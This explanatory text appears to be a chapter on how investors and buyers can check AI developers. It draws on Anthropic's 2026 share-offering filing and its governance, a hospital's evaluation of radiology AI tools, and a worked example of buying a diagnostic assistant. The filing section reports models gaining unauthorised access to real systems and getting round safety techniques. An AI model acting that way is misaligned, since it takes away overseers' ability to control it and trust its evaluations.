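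Suppliers can also have a financial interest in avoiding a long pause. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares in November. Broadcom therefore has unusually good access to Anthropic's managers, but a long pause could hurt it as a supplier, lender and shareholder.

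The best answer to this objection is that some investors own a little of everything, so they share in the losses as well as the gains. Suppose the hypothetical developer could earn $50 million more by dropping a safeguard that prevents $60 million of ransom losses at other companies. A fund that owns 1% of the developer and nothing else would gain $500,000. A pension fund that owns 1% of all the companies involved would lose $100,000 overall, so it should want the safeguard. Many large funds are more like the pension fund, but their managers would have to notice losses spread across hundreds of companies. Even then, the funds would ignore harm to people who own no shares.

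### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its main share-offering document on 26 October 2026. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Nolan reports that Anthropic also said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques.

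Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The complaint is fair, but it is about the law, because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares. An investor who wants to know about harm to others has to read Anthropic's risk reports as well.

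Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also shows how little control outside investors have. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, has almost no voting rights.

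If every outside shareholder voted for a safety resolution that the founders opposed, the resolution would still fail. The OECD's advice to file resolutions and vote against directors is therefore of limited use at Anthropic. Shareholders who wanted faster releases would fail too, and preventing that is part of the structure's purpose. Sharma explains that an outside investor can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keeps them throughout the case. At Anthropic's size, a stake that large could cost tens of billions of dollars.

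Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' profits against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure the public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The company's automated-research threshold covers a similar ability and in some circumstances obliges it to delay, which could be very costly.

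### Five tools that disappointed a hospital

Customers can at least test a product on their own work. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital did this when evaluating five AI tools. For 11 months in 2019, the researchers observed 23 managers, most of whom also practised as radiologists. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings, conducted 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles about diagnostic AI.

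Of the five tools, one estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, one outlined brain tumours, two looked for breast cancer, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency. The managers chose them partly for their high AUC, a common measure of how well a tool separates one group of cases from another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The managers then compared each tool's answers with those of the hospital's own specialists. None of the five tools met expectations. When the brain tool's outlines appeared on a screen, one manager said, "The segmentation is atrocious!" The tool had marked part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

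The managers traced much of the problem to the "ground truth", the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a tool. For many diagnostic tools, these answers are radiologists' opinions. In the United States, radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on a first mammogram. If they labelled the mammograms of 1,000 women with cancer and missed 120, a tool that matched their labels exactly would miss the same 120 and still get a perfect score. Doctors also use other scans and the patient's history, whereas some of the tools used only one or two images.

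This evidence comes from one hospital, and the technology is now old. A current frontier model can read a patient's notes alongside several scans, so it may not have the last of these problems. The hospital's tests also relied largely on specialists' opinions, so a poor result could mean that the tool was wrong or that two groups of doctors disagreed. But the main lesson still applies, because a more capable model can also score highly against unreliable answers.

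In an article for Warwick Business School, Lifshitz-Assaf recommends using objective results such as biopsies wherever possible. Buyers should ask who labelled the data, how expert they were, what evidence they used and how closely the data match the intended use. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) calls a vendor's reluctance to discuss these points "a serious red flag". For medical tools that need approval in the United States, buyers can check the answers on the regulator's website.

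### A hospital chooses a diagnostic assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that reads chest X-rays together with patients' notes. A small vendor built it on a frontier developer's model. The vendor says it detects 95% of serious disease.

The hospital tests the assistant on 5,000 past X-rays from patients whose later scans, biopsies or medical records settled the diagnosis. Of these patients, 100 had a serious disease, and the assistant finds 86 of them. If the vendor's figure were right for this hospital, a result that low would occur less than once in 1,000 such tests.

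The assistant may still be useful, because it and the doctors miss different patients. Doctors find 88 of the 100 alone and 92 with the assistant. The four extra patients could be luck, so the hospital should repeat the test with more cases. If the difference holds, and 800 of the 40,000 patients the hospital X-rays each year have a serious disease, the assistant would help doctors find 32 more of them. But if it also raised false alarms from 5% to 7% of healthy patients, another 784 people would need a follow-up scan, or about 25 for each extra patient found.

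The benefit could also disappear after the purchase. If doctors gradually stopped looking for themselves and accepted whatever the assistant suggested, they would find 688 cases a year, 16 fewer than without it. The hospital can watch for this by hiding the assistant's answer in a random sample of cases until the doctor has recorded an opinion. The same records would show whether doctors were ignoring the assistant. Lifshitz-Assaf describes at least one organisation where senior managers credited an AI tool with good results and made staff redundant. This is dangerous when staff have been relying on their own judgement rather than the tool.

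For other harms, the hospital has to rely partly or entirely on evidence from the vendor and the developer:

| Possible harm | What the hospital can check | What it has to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | Results for its own patients, by age, sex and ethnic group | Who labelled the training data, and how |
| Leaks of patient data | Its own network and staff access | Where the data go, who can see them, and whether anyone trains on them |
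| Errors after an update | The same 5,000 X-rays, run again | Notice of every new version, and time to test it |
| Hidden misalignment or tampering | Very little | Alignment tests, incident records and outside assessments |
| Harm to the people who label data | Almost nothing | The names of suppliers, and what support they give workers |
| Misuse of the same model for weapons or cyberattacks | Nothing useful | The developer's risk report, and evidence that its safeguards work |

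The vendor may not have all of this evidence, because it is also a customer of the developer. The hospital should ask the vendor to pass the questions on to the developer, and should record any unanswered question as "unknown".

The hospital can also reduce the risk from questions the vendor hasn't answered by restricting what the assistant can do. A hidden fault can do less damage if the assistant can read records but cannot change them, order treatment or contact patients. If the vendor won't explain where patient data go, however, the hospital should not buy the assistant, because compensation could not make leaked records private again.

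These limits do not address weapons or cyberattacks, and the developer would sell the model to others whether or not this hospital bought it. The hospital can still join other hospitals in asking for the evidence, and sign a one-year contract instead of a five-year one. If the developer then stopped publishing its risk reports, the hospital could press for an explanation and, if it got none, look for another supplier when the contract ended.
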